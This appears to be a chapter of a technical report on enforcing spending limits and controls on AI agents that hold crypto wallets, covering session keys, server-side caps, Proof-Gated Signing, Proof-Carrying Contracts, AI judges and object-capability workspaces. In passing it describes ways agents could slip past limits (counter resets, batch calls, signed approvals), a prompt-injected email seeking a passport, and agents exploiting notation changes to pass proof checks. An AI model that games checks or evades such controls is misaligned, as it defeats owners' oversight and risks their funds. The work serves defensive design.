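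Neither draft specifies how to enforce the limits. Isailovic and colleagues require wallets to enforce permissions correctly but leave the method to each wallet. They also warn that the wallet may grant something different from what the app requested, as happens in their sample exchange. The app asks for 500 million wei (the smallest unit of ether) with an expiry time and allows no adjustments, but the reply grants 65,536 times as much and contains no expiry rule. Both sums are worth a fraction of a dollar, but staff who set up a real permission should read the terms in the reply.

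*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), the proposal aimed most directly at AI agents, defines an account that acts only when a request complies with a policy the owner has registered. Cronian and Johnson submitted it in March 2026, and it reached Final status by November. That status means the text is stable, but it doesn't show that the policy is sufficient.

The policy would leave large gaps for the charity. Its spending limits are in wei, and an ordinary USDC transfer sends zero wei, so even a limit of zero would let it through. The policy lists permitted contracts but not permitted payees. It names permitted actions with words such as "transfer", without defining which function calls each word covers. An account that enforced only these fields, with the USDC contract on its list, could let the agent send all 20,000 USDC to a stranger.

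The name of the policy's `minVerificationScore` field could also lead to mistakes, because the field sets a maximum. A higher score means a riskier agent, so the account must reject any agent whose score exceeds this value.

### A design on another blockchain

On Starknet, a network built on top of Ethereum, every account is a smart contract, so an account can check its own transactions without EntryPoint. Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* describes an account for AI agents. The owner registers each session key with a start time, an end time, one permitted contract, and a limit on how much of one token the key can spend every 24 hours. The owner can also revoke all session keys at once.

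This is simpler and weaker than the charity's policy. It has no list of payees and no cap on the total, so an agent with a limit of 2,000 USDC could send that much to a stranger every day. The documentation describes the limit as rolling, but the counter resets after 24 hours, so an agent can spend two days' allowance by paying just before and just after the reset.

Forgetting to fill in a field is also dangerous, because an empty field grants the widest permission. A contract address of zero lets the key call any contract, and a token address of zero means there is no spending limit. It would be safer if an empty field permitted nothing.

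### Limits on a company's server

Many agent wallets apply their limits before a request reaches the blockchain. Circle's agent wallets, for example, have caps per transaction, day, week and month on the token USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. They also have lists of permitted or blocked recipients and contracts. If the owner sets no cap, a default of 100 USDC per month applies. Circle itself rejects requests that break any of these limits.

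The blockchain doesn't enforce any of Circle's limits, so a spender the agent has already approved can still collect the full approved amount after the charity lowers its cap at Circle.

The two arrangements differ in several ways that matter to the charity:

| | Limits in the account's contract | Limits on a company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the charity must trust | The contract's authors, the blockchain, and anyone who can change the contract | The company, its staff, and whoever holds the signing key |
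| Cost of a check | A network fee, even for some refused payments | Part of the company's price |
| Time to withdraw a permission | Until the blockchain includes a transaction | Immediate |
| Changing a rule | A signed transaction, and new code for a new kind of rule | A change of settings |
| What the limits cover | Every payment from the account | Requests sent through the company |

Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) compares two kinds of wallet and advises against relying on an on-chain change as an emergency stop. Alchemy sells both kinds, so it has a commercial interest, but the reasoning is sound. If staff notice a theft and revoke the session key on the blockchain, the agent can keep paying until the network includes that transaction, whereas if they revoke a key on a server, the agent's next request fails. The charity's contract would still limit the loss during the wait to what remains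 of the daily allowance, or to two days' allowance if the counter resets before the transaction is included.

Alchemy recommends checking requests on a server and using the contract as a second line of defence. If an attacker took over the server, the contract would still cap the loss at 5,000. But this combination works only if the agent can't bypass the server. If the contract accepts the session key alone, the agent can send its request straight to any bundler, and revoking its access on the server won't stop it.

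The contract can fix this by requiring a signature from the server as well. Stellar's *Advanced contract account patterns*, a guide for another blockchain, calls this arrangement a "policy signer" and suggests it for large transfers. However, payments then stop whenever the server is down.

Limits enforced by a server are easy to change, which can also work against the charity. Circle confirms a new limit with a one-time code sent by email, and an agent that handles invoices may be able to read that email. The code should go to an inbox the agent can't open.

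### Common mistakes in the checks

A policy can name the right contract and still be too broad. One of Alchemy's permission types, `contract-access`, allows every function on a named contract. For USDC, this includes `approve`, which lets another address withdraw tokens later, and a limit on transfers misses those withdrawals. Alchemy's token allowance avoids this problem by counting approvals as well as transfers, and Starknet Agentic's account counts `approve` and two spellings of the function that increases an existing approval. But a list of functions to count misses any function that has the same effect under another name. The charity's code permits only `transfer`, so nobody has to identify the dangerous functions in advance.

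An approval can also be a signed message. USDC accepts a message in which an owner approves a spender, and anyone can submit it to the blockchain later. The agent can sign this message without calling a contract, so a check on the account's calls never runs. The account should therefore reject the session key's signature on anything except a payment request. Alchemy's wallets for coding agents treat signing such messages as a separate permission, which the owner can withhold.

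Many accounts have a batch function that makes several calls in one request. If the gate checks only the first call, the agent can put a small payment to the printer first and a large one to a stranger second. Many accounts also treat a call from themselves as if the owner had made it, so a session key that can make the account call itself may be able to raise its own limits. Stellar's guide tells developers to inspect nested calls as well as the outermost one. A simpler rule for the charity is to refuse batches, since it pays only a few invoices a week.

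Counting spending separately for each key is as much a problem as counting it separately for each sub-agent. Starknet Agentic's account does this, so the daily limit doubles if staff issue a replacement key and forget to revoke the old one. The code earlier in this section has the same weakness, because it stores the totals in `p`, the record for one key. Keeping one set of totals for the whole account would fix it.

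Mistaken units can make a limit meaningless. Blockchains store amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, which varies by token. One USDC is 10⁶ units, whereas one STRK, Starknet's own token, is 10¹⁸. Starknet Agentic's sample code sets a limit of 1,000 STRK by writing a 1 followed by 21 zeros. Someone who changed the token to USDC but kept that number would set a limit of 10¹⁵ dollars. Writing just 1,000 for USDC would limit the agent to a tenth of a cent. Staff would notice the low limit on the first invoice, but the high one would cause no visible problem until a theft. A test payment slightly above the intended limit would reveal the high limit.

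### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an AI agent gave away tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set up the agent, Lobstar Wilde, with a social media account and a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

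On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent everything it had, about 52.4 million tokens.

ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a user's suggestion that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number from a program, which made the amount a thousand times too large. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin*, gives 52,439 as the intended amount without mentioning that the figure was a guess.

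Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gives a different account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these the agent learned that it often gave tokens away, but not that it already owned millions of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought.

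Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the agent sent exactly its entire balance, which would be a coincidence if the only error were a factor of a thousand. Still, 52,000 is a reasonable estimate of the intended gift, because $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 to 63,000 tokens at the prices implied by the reports.

Those reports disagree about the loss. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 later, after the price had risen. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 at the transfer and almost $550,000 later, while Pash says roughly $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. That figure is the best guide to the tokens' value in a quick sale.

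A limit of 100,000 tokens per transfer would have blocked the mistaken payment, which was 524 times the limit. It would still have allowed the usual gifts, since 100,000 tokens were worth between about $480 and $860. The check works under either explanation because it uses the amount in the request, not the agent's memory of its balance. A limit per payment is well suited to stopping a single large mistake like this one.

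A limit that counted only SOL, or only dollar tokens as Circle's caps do, would not have stopped the transfer. Pash had put in $50,000, and a worst-case loss computed from that deposit would have missed the tokens that strangers added later. The charity's policy permits calls only to the USDC contract, so it would have blocked the transfer before checking any limit on the amount.

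## Checking an action's effects and requiring a proof

The charity's account permits only plain USDC transfers, whose effects staff can predict. Other calls are less predictable. If some donors give ether and the charity wants its agent to sell it for USDC to pay the suppliers, the account has to permit calls to an exchange. How much USDC a call brings in depends on the state of the exchange when the call runs.

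### State drift

Many exchanges on Ethereum are contracts that hold two currencies and set the price by a formula. Suppose one holds 2,000 ether and 5 million USDC. A trader can put in one currency and take out the other, as long as the product of the two holdings doesn't fall. The charity sells 4 ether, worth $10,000 at a market price of $2,500 each. After a 0.3% fee, the exchange counts this as 3.988 ether and pays 5,000,000 × 3.988 ÷ 2,003.988, or about 9,950 USDC.

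If other people sell 60 ether to the exchange first, the charity's call brings in only about 9,380 USDC. The contract, function and arguments are the same, so a list of permitted calls treats the two sales alike. A gate that calculated the result in advance would also approve the bad sale if the other trades arrived after its check. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, uses the term "state drift" for this kind of change in the blockchain's state between a transaction's check and its execution.

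Attackers can cause drift on purpose. A trader who sees a large pending sale can sell first, which pushes the price down, and buy back at a lower price afterwards. The owner of a contract with replaceable code can swap in a version that steals. Some token contracts take a fee on every transfer, and the contract's owner can raise it.

*Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, by the security company Scam Sniffer, describes a theft that exploited the delay between a transaction's simulation and its execution. Many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it, by running it on a copy of the current state and displaying the result. A phishing site offered its victim some free ether, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount coming in. The site's operators then changed the state of their contract. The victim signed about 30 seconds later and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.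 Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh their simulations more often, which shortens the delay but can't eliminate it, because the transaction always executes after the last simulation.

A call to an exchange normally includes the smallest amount the trader will accept, and this minimum would have stopped the charity's bad sale. But the agent sets the minimum, and a deceived agent may set it to zero.

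### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh's answer is to have the account test the result of a transaction as part of the transaction itself. A guard, which is a program separate from the agent, holds the signing key. When the agent proposes one or more calls, the guard takes these steps:

1. It runs the calls on a copy of the current blockchain and reads the effects on the account's balances, approvals and ownership of other contracts.
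2. It refuses if the calls send value to an ordinary account that isn't a listed payee, leave an untrusted spender with an approval, give away a contract the account owns, or move a token for which the guard has no price.
3. It asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, to find prices at which the simulated result would break a loss rule. The search covers every price within a band around the reported one. If the solver finds such prices, the guard refuses and gives them to the agent as the reason.
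4. It turns the simulated result into post-conditions, which are conditions that the account tests after the calls run. The account may not send more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there.
5. It asks the solver whether any result that meets the post-conditions could break the loss rule. If so, it tries again with 100% in place of 99%, and refuses if that fails too.
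6. It signs the calls and the post-conditions together. The account runs the calls, tests the conditions, and cancels everything if one of them fails.

For each token a, the loss rule uses the change in the account's balance (Δₐ), the token's price (pₐ), and the amount paid to listed payees (πₐ).

```
L(Δ, p) = − Σ Δₐ pₐ − Σ πₐ pₐ
V(Δ, p) = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) pₐ

Rule:  L ≤ s·V + f   and   spent + L ≤ W
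```

L is the value the account loses after subtracting everything it received and everything it paid to listed payees. V is the value it sent out, excluding those payments. The first half of the rule limits the loss on one transaction to a fraction s of V plus a small fixed sum f. The second half limits the total loss over a session to a budget W. In Ghosh's experiments, s was 3%, f was $25, W was $5,000, and the price band was 0.5% on either side of the reported price.

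In the simulation of the charity's sale, 4 ether leave and 9,950 USDC arrive. The worst prices in the band are the highest for ether, $2,512.50, and the lowest for USDC, $0.995. At these prices, V is 4 × 2,512.50 = $10,050. L is 10,050 − 9,950 × 0.995 = $149.75. The rule allows a loss of 0.03 × 10,050 + 25 = $326.50, so the simulated sale passes.

The guard then sets post-conditions that at most 4 ether may leave and at least 0.99 × 9,950 = 9,850.50 USDC must arrive. If only that minimum arrives, the loss at the worst prices is 10,050 − 9,850.50 × 0.995 = $248.75, which is still within the limit, so the guard signs. The sale goes through if the exchange would now pay 9,900 USDC. If it would pay only 9,380, the account cancels the sale and keeps its 4 ether, but still pays a network fee.

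This example needs no solver, because the worst case is always at an extreme of the band. Ghosh concedes that the same is true of the whole loss rule. The solver is there so the guard can handle more complicated policies in the same way, such as a minimum total holding of dollar tokens.

### What the theorem guarantees

The premise of Ghosh's soundness theorem is the statement that the solver establishes in step 5. In that statement, c lists the lowest balance changes that the post-conditions allow. In the sale, these are −4 ether and +9,850.50 USDC.

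```
For every p in the band and every Δ ≥ c:
    L(Δ, p) ≤ s·V(c, p) + f   and   spent + L(Δ, p) ≤ W
```

If this statement is true and the account completes the transaction without cancelling it, the real balance changes satisfy the loss rule at every price in the band, whatever happened on the blockchain after the check. The proof uses two facts. First, the account runs the calls and tests the result in a single transaction, so no other transaction can come between them. Second, when s is below 1, receiving more of any token can only improve the account's position under the rule, so the minimum amounts in c are the worst case.

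A payment of 600 USDC to the printer gives Δ = −600 and π = 600, so L is zero. The budget W therefore doesn't limit payments to listed suppliers, and the charity still needs the account's ordinary payment limits. The loss rule covers trades made at a terrible price on an approved exchange, which those limits missed.

The theorem assumes that the guard's code is correct, that the agent can't sign without the guard, that the account's contract works, that tokens report balances correctly, and that the policy expresses what the owner wants. The simulation needs less trust. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* points out that most wallets get the blockchain's state from a few outside companies and have no way to verify it. A false simulation could not break Ghosh's loss rule, because the solver checks the post-conditions and the account enforces them on the real result.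 But it could hide an approval to a stranger, because the guard checks only the approvals that appear in the simulation.

The remaining assumption is that the true price lies within the band. The guard gets market prices from a price feed, which is one kind of oracle, a service that supplies a contract with facts from outside the blockchain. Suppose ether has risen to $3,000 but the feed still reports $2,500. The sale of 4 ether for 9,950 USDC passes every check, although the charity loses $2,050. A bad feed can also block legitimate trades. In one experiment, 183 of 200 ordinary transactions passed when exchange prices stayed close to the feed, but only 155 passed when exchange prices drifted away from it.

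### The test and its limits

Ghosh tested the method on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, more than $1 reached an attacker or was destroyed, or a contract changed owner.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
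| List of permitted calls and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% (131 of 140) | 97.5% (117 of 120) | $42,000 |

In the 50 scenarios with state drift, simulation alone missed all 50, and the list missed 40. With the full method, which includes post-conditions, no attacker gained anything. The account cancelled the transaction in 40 scenarios. In the other 10, the attacker read the post-conditions while the transaction was waiting but found no profitable trade that satisfied them. The result in those 10 depended on the exchange's 0.3% fee, which the attacker had to pay twice. In general, a well-informed attacker can take up to about 1% of what the account should receive, because the post-conditions tolerate a shortfall of that size.

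All nine misses were slow drains, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps on an exchange that paid slightly too little, losing about 1.8% each time. Every swap was within the 3% limit, so only the session budget stopped the series, after losses of $4,530 to $4,760. Each new session has a new budget, so an attacker who can keep starting sessions can repeat the theft, just as weekly renewals multiplied the charity's worst-case loss.

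The three harmless transactions that the guard refused were swaps of more than $100,000 with real costs of 2.2–2.6%. The price band adds about one percentage point to the calculated loss, which put them over 3%. The budget can also block harmless transactions, because fees count as losses. In three of five long sessions of harmless transactions, it began refusing them after 23 to 31 had gone through.

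Ghosh designed both the method and the scenarios, so 93.6% is not an estimate of how often the method would stop real attackers. Designers can overlook attacks, as an independent audit of the first draft showed. In that draft, the guard credited a payment at the amount the agent sent, so if a token took a fee on transfers, part of the payment could go to the token's owner without counting as a loss.

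Ghosh corrected this and added ten scenarios in which the fee was zero during the check and rose to between 30% and 90% before execution. The account's balance changed exactly as the simulation predicted, so testing that balance alone did not detect the attacks. They failed only because the account also tested how much the payee had received. When Ghosh removed that test, all ten attacks succeeded.

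The tests added about 41,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, to a typical transaction. Ghosh estimates the cost at 10 cents to $3, depending on network fees. It is unclear how much protection the tests provide in practice, because Ghosh did not measure how often the results of real transactions differ between simulation and execution.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Post-conditions work because a blockchain can cancel a transaction that turns out badly. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a passport scan to a thief. For these, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove beforehand that every possible result is acceptable.

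The agent runs inside the Airlock, a program that holds whatever needs protection and carries out the agent's tool calls. Two parties who distrust each other can share an Airlock after using attestation to check which software it runs. They sign a contract, written in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal, and rules for any money the Airlock holds in escrow until the work is done. This contract is not a smart contract, though it could make payments through one.

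Ciliberto and colleagues follow one example throughout. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees.
- Only the consulate may receive the passport.
- Every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. Once the agent proves it has reached the goal, the agency receives 300 EUR from a separate escrow without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the money returns to the family.

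The Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book a night there for 260 EUR. Every tool comes with a model, a description of all the states a call might lead to. The Airlock uses this model and the clauses to write the statement the agent must prove, which is that every state the call could lead to satisfies every clause. A successful booking would leave the family with a hotel that has no rating, so the statement is false. The agent can't produce a valid proof, and the Airlock doesn't make the booking. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5.

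The agent then asks to book the first night at the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, for 900 EUR. It proves that, whether or not the booking succeeds, it will have committed at most 900 EUR and the hotel's rating will be above 7. The Airlock checks the proof, and the booking goes ahead. Later, an injected email contains an instruction to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack.

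In symbols, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, View(s) be the part of s that the agent can see, and D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in s, could lead to s′ during or after the call. An agent that sees v must prove this:

```
For every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s):
    there is some s′ with D(i, s, s′), and
    every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′)
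```

The proof must cover every state that fits what the agent can see, so hidden information can't make an accepted call unsafe. Some s′ must also exist, because if the model listed no results for a call, it would be trivially true that all of them satisfy the clauses.

It also matters that the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that can redefine the notation can turn a hard statement into a trivial one and then supply a valid proof of it. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited changes to notation in a system that checked their proofs.

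State drift is a problem here too, because the world can change while the agent works on its proof. The Airlock regularly runs a control routine. The agent chooses how many rounds of the routine to allow for, and its proof must cover every state that could arise during those rounds. The control routine also acts when costs rise without any call. If cloud computing jobs cost 2 EUR a minute and can take five minutes to stop, a budget of 100 EUR is safe only if the routine starts stopping them before the bill passes 90 EUR.

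Ciliberto and colleagues argue that proofs allow more freedom than fixed rules. A limit of 600 EUR per night would keep a three-night trip within 2,000 EUR, but it would forbid spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others, which totals only 1,900. This example overstates the advantage of proofs, because a gate that keeps a running total, like the charity's, would allow the same bookings. All three clauses of the travel contract can be checked using sums, lists and recorded numbers, so an ordinary gate could enforce them. Proofs become worthwhile when deciding whether an action is safe takes reasoning that nobody can reduce to a simple rule in advance.

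### The guarantees and who answers for them

The main theorem gives four guarantees, which hold even for a hostile agent:

- What the clauses are meant to protect stays protected from the start of the contract until it closes.
- The escrow goes to the agency only if the goal has been reached when the release begins.
- The Airlock ends the contract early only for a reason the contract lists.
- If there is a deadline, the release or the early ending begins by then.

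None of them guarantees that the family will get its trip. If the agent can't find the proofs it needs, nothing happens until the refund at the deadline.

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record, before signing, who is responsible for each one. The parties choose whom to name, and the last column gives a natural allocation for the travel contract.

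| Assumption | What it means for the trip | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | No false statement about a booking gets through | The checker's developers |
| Each tool's model includes everything that can happen during a call | The model allows for a booking fee | The tool's developer and the booking service |
| The control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one | The refund begins before the 30 days run out | The contract's author |
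| The Airlock runs as specified | The booking it makes is the one in the proof | The Airlock's operator |
| The records remain true of the world | A room recorded as reserved is still reserved | The tool's developer and the hotel |
| The clauses and goal express what the parties want | The hotel dates match the trip | The family and the agency |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has no other access to the passport | The Airlock's operator |

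Naming someone responsible for an assumption doesn't make it true. If a hotel accepts responsibility for a lost reservation, the family has someone to claim against but still has no room. Whether the claim would succeed is a legal question.

Good design can make some of the assumptions easier to meet. To keep its spending records true, the Airlock records the maximum amount of a payment before asking the payment provider to allow the payment. It keeps the entry even if the provider doesn't reply, because a charge may still arrive. If the charity authorised a card payment of 600 EUR and the provider allowed charges 5% above the limit, the entry would have to be 630 EUR. The recorded total is then never less than the total charged, as long as the provider keeps to its own limits.

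Ghosh's method assumes less about outside services than Proof-Carrying Contracts does, though it covers only tokens with a known price. The account will cancel a sale that brings in too little, even if the exchange behaves in a way nobody modelled. Proof-Carrying Contracts can protect passports and reservations, but if a tool's model omits a single effect, an accepted proof may give no protection.

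The two methods also divide the work differently. Ghosh's guard does all the work, typically in under a fifth of a second, and the agent proposes calls as usual. Ciliberto and colleagues have the agent find a proof, which is harder than checking one, and the Airlock check it. They have verified their theorems by computer in the proof language Lean, but they wrote the travel session themselves as an illustration. They have not measured how often agents find proofs in time, or how many harmless actions fail for lack of one.

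### Where an AI model supplies the verdict

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family or whether a translation reads well. In the travel contract, the hotel ratings come from what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, which is a procedure such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The parties specify the expert when they sign and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest the same approach for smart contracts. An AI judge would check the work against the terms, and the contract would pay if the work passed. The researchers add that such judges need protection from manipulation and should come from independent bodies.

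The draft Ethereum standard *ERC-8183*, by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), gives a single judge, called the evaluator, the power to decide whether a provider receives the payment a client has put in escrow for a job. The evaluator can be an AI model's account, a contract that checks a proof, or even the client. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread passed on a warning that a provider who secretly controls the evaluator's account can approve its own work and collect the money without doing the job, and the record will look normal. The provider also risks going unpaid, because once the job's deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even if the provider has delivered and the evaluator hasn't replied.

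It is uncertain how accurate an AI judge would be. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 disputed bets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. Polymarket settles bets through an oracle called UMA. Someone puts down a deposit and proposes an answer, which stands unless another person challenges it. If someone does, the holders of UMA's token vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result in 232 cases (89.6%). The worst, a version of GPT-4o with web search, matched it in 71.4%.

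A model can agree with the vote and still be wrong. One dispute, in a market with over $200 million in trades, was over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The voters decided that he had not, and many traders objected. The scores may also be too high, because the models could search the web and Wen and colleagues relied on a prompt to keep them from using information published after the decision. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), a review, reports a similar figure of about 89% for a system built on GPT-4, over 1,660 cases.

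A judge may do much worse when someone is trying to deceive it. Ghosh had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of the scripted scenarios, half of them harmful, and it stopped 58.3% of the attacks. Without seeing a simulation, it stopped all five swaps that another trader was waiting to exploit, because the agent had set the minimum amount it would accept to zero. But it approved all five deposits into a fake service for moving money between blockchains, because they looked identical to deposits into a real one. Seeing the simulation made the model approve more trades on an exchange whose owner was about to replace the code. It approved two of five without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation had run on the old, harmless code.

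Some designs use several judges. In another post in the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer describes sending a piece of work to Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Two approved it and one rejected it for lack of evidence. This fell short of the required level of agreement, so the evaluator refused payment. Using several models helps if they make different mistakes, but it helps much less against a forged document that would fool all three.

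The theorem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* still holds when an AI model supplies the ratings, but its guarantee is weaker. Every booked hotel will have received at least a 7 from the agreed procedure, but some may still be bad. Recording the first verdict stops the agent from resubmitting a hotel until it passes, but the agent can still submit many bad hotels. If the judge wrongly passes one bad hotel in ten, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits ten bad hotels has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. A contract can reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests.

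The harm that a deceived judge can do depends on what its verdict controls. If the charity requires a judge's approval in addition to the supplier list and the payment limits, an attacker who deceives the judge can still only obtain payments that the list and limits allow. If the verdict alone releases an escrow, the client can lose all the money in it. Suppose the charity hires another agent to translate its leaflets for 300 USDC. If it paid in three stages of 100 USDC and had someone read each part before funding the next, a wrong verdict would lose it at most 100 USDC.

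## Building the agent's workspace from object capabilities

The gates described so far restrict the use of general tools, such as one that could pay any account. A workspace built from object capabilities contains no such tools. It starts empty, and the charity adds one object for each thing the agent may do.

### An object that can pay one supplier

Suppose the charity's staff have an object named `account`, whose `transfer` function can send USDC to anyone. They keep it and use it to make a weaker object for the agent, which is an example of attenuation:

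```
makePayer(account, payee, limit):
    left = limit
    return an object with one function:
        pay(amount):
            require amount is a whole number above 0
            require amount <= left
            left = left - amount
            account.transfer(payee, amount)

payPrinter = makePayer(account, printer, 2,000 USDC)
workspace  = an empty workspace, plus payPrinter
```

The model produces only text, such as `payPrinter.pay(600)`. A program runs that text inside the workspace, where the name `payPrinter` refers to an object. If the model writes `account.transfer(stranger, 600)`, the line fails because the workspace has no `account`. The `payPrinter` object uses `account` internally, but it offers only `pay`, so the agent can't use it to reach `account`.

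The `pay` function takes an amount but no payee, so the model cannot pay a new account even if a fraudster convinces it that the printer has changed banks. The printer itself can still cheat the charity with inflated invoices, up to 2,000 USDC in all.

Small mistakes in `makePayer` would undo the limit. Without the test that the amount is above 0, a request to pay −5,000 would pass the next test and could raise `left` to 7,000. A real version also has to save the counter, which here is only in the program's memory, because the agent gets another 2,000 if a restart creates `payPrinter` again.

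When a transaction fails, a blockchain undoes all of its steps, but an ordinary program leaves the completed ones in place. If `transfer` fails here, the agent loses part of its allowance even though no money moved. That error is safe for the charity, and the code should restore the allowance only after confirming that no payment went out.

### Delegating and withdrawing a power

The agent may want a second agent to handle the leaflet orders. It can make a weaker object for its helper, and staff can make sure that they are able to cut both agents off:

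```
weaken(payer, limit):
    left = limit
    return an object with one function:
        pay(amount):
            require amount is a whole number above 0
            require amount <= left
            left = left - amount
            payer.pay(amount)

makeRevocable(payer):
    active = true
    forwarder = an object with one function:
        pay(amount):
            require active
            payer.pay(amount)
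    stop():
        active = false
    return forwarder, stop

forPrinter, stop = makeRevocable(payPrinter)    (staff keep stop)
forLeaflets = weaken(forPrinter, 600 USDC)      (the agent does this)
```

Staff now put `forPrinter` in the agent's workspace in place of `payPrinter`, and the agent passes `forLeaflets` to its helper. Each of the helper's payments must pass the helper's limit of 600, then the staff-controlled switch, then the original limit of 2,000. If the first agent has already paid 1,700, the helper can pay at most 300, because the weaker object has to call the stronger one and so shares its counter. Two copied entries in a permissions table could each allow the full amount.

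Calling `stop` disables both agents' objects and any that the helper has made for others. Miller, Yee and Shapiro use a forwarder of this kind to answer the common claim that nobody can revoke a capability. Calling `stop` can't recall a payment already sent, and it fails if the agent ever had `payPrinter` itself, because that object doesn't check the switch.

Staff therefore have to build in revocation before they hand anything over. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by zmanian makes this point and advises designers to assume that agents share every capability they receive. The assumption is sensible even when agents can't pass objects to one another, since the helper could make payments whenever another agent asked.

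### What the language must guarantee

This design is no more secure than the language that runs it. In ordinary Python, a program can read the hidden variable `account` out of the function that uses it. In C, a program can compute a memory address and treat whatever it finds there as an object. A capability language has to prevent both.

JavaScript already hides such variables and doesn't let programs turn numbers into references. Its weakness is that all the code in a program shares certain functions. Any script can usually call `fetch` to contact servers on the internet. All arrays also share built-in functions, and a script can replace one with a version that keeps a copy of whatever passes through it. If the charity's own code then put `account` in an array, the script could get hold of it.

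Hardened JavaScript closes these gaps with three additions. `lockdown` freezes the shared built-in objects. `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable from it, so that one agent can't replace the `pay` function in an object that another agent uses. A `Compartment` runs code with its own set of global names. According to the documentation of SES, the software that adds these features to ordinary JavaScript engines, a compartment starts without `fetch` or anything else that the surrounding system would normally supply. The charity's workspace would look like this:

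```
lockdown();
const workspace = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ forPrinter }),
  __options__: true,
});
workspace.evaluate(codeFromModel);
```

The last line matters as much as the first because, according to the project's website, HardenedJS, `lockdown` doesn't remove powerful objects from the program's original global scope. If a developer ran the model's code there instead of in the compartment, that code could still use the network.

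A compartment also can't stop code that loops forever. Endo, a set of tools built around Hardened JavaScript, includes a background program that runs guest programs in separate worker processes, which an operator can shut down. A guest that needs another power has to ask for it, and the user decides whether to grant it. Kris Kowal, the technical lead of a newer project called Familiar, describes it in the Hacker News thread as a new kind of user agent for managing and extending what bots and apps can do.

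Outside AI, the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask and the blockchain project Agoric rely on Hardened JavaScript to confine third-party plugins and smart contracts.

### Capabilities sent between machines

A reference works as a capability inside one computer because the language controls the memory. Another computer receives only bits, which anyone can make up, so a capability sent between computers must contain something nobody can guess or forge, such as a long secret number or a signature.

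The macaroon, which Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, names as the closest ancestor of a design for agents, is a token that its holder can restrict but not broaden. It depends on a keyed hash H, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key and which doesn't reveal the key:

```
s0 = H(secret key, "pay the printer, at most 2,000")
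s1 = H(s0, "at most 600")
```

The payment service, which knows the secret key, gives the first agent the top line of text and s0. The agent computes s1 and gives its helper both lines of text and s1, but not s0. When the helper requests a payment, the service recomputes s1 from the text and enforces both limits. The helper can't drop the second line because it would then need s0.

Neither number records what the agents have spent. If the charity's payment service runs on two servers that don't share records, the agent can present the same token to both and spend 2,000 at each. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, calls a signed budget without a shared record "replayable budget metadata." The document proposes a common store that every server must consult, with this formula for what remains:

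```
remaining = total − consumed − reserved
```

Suppose the agent has spent 900 of its 2,000 and requests 600.

1. The store checks that at least 600 remains, adds 600 to `reserved`, and records the request under a number that nobody can use again. If another server asks for 600 at the same moment, the store refuses because only 500 remains.
2. Just before the server sends the payment, the store checks that no one has revoked the capability, and moves the 600 from `reserved` to `consumed`.
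3. The server reports whether the payment succeeded. If it can't tell, the 600 stays consumed.

The store gives money back to the budget only if it can prove that the payment never reached step 2. This can leave an honest agent with less to spend after a crash, but it prevents a thief from spending the same allowance twice by causing a timeout.

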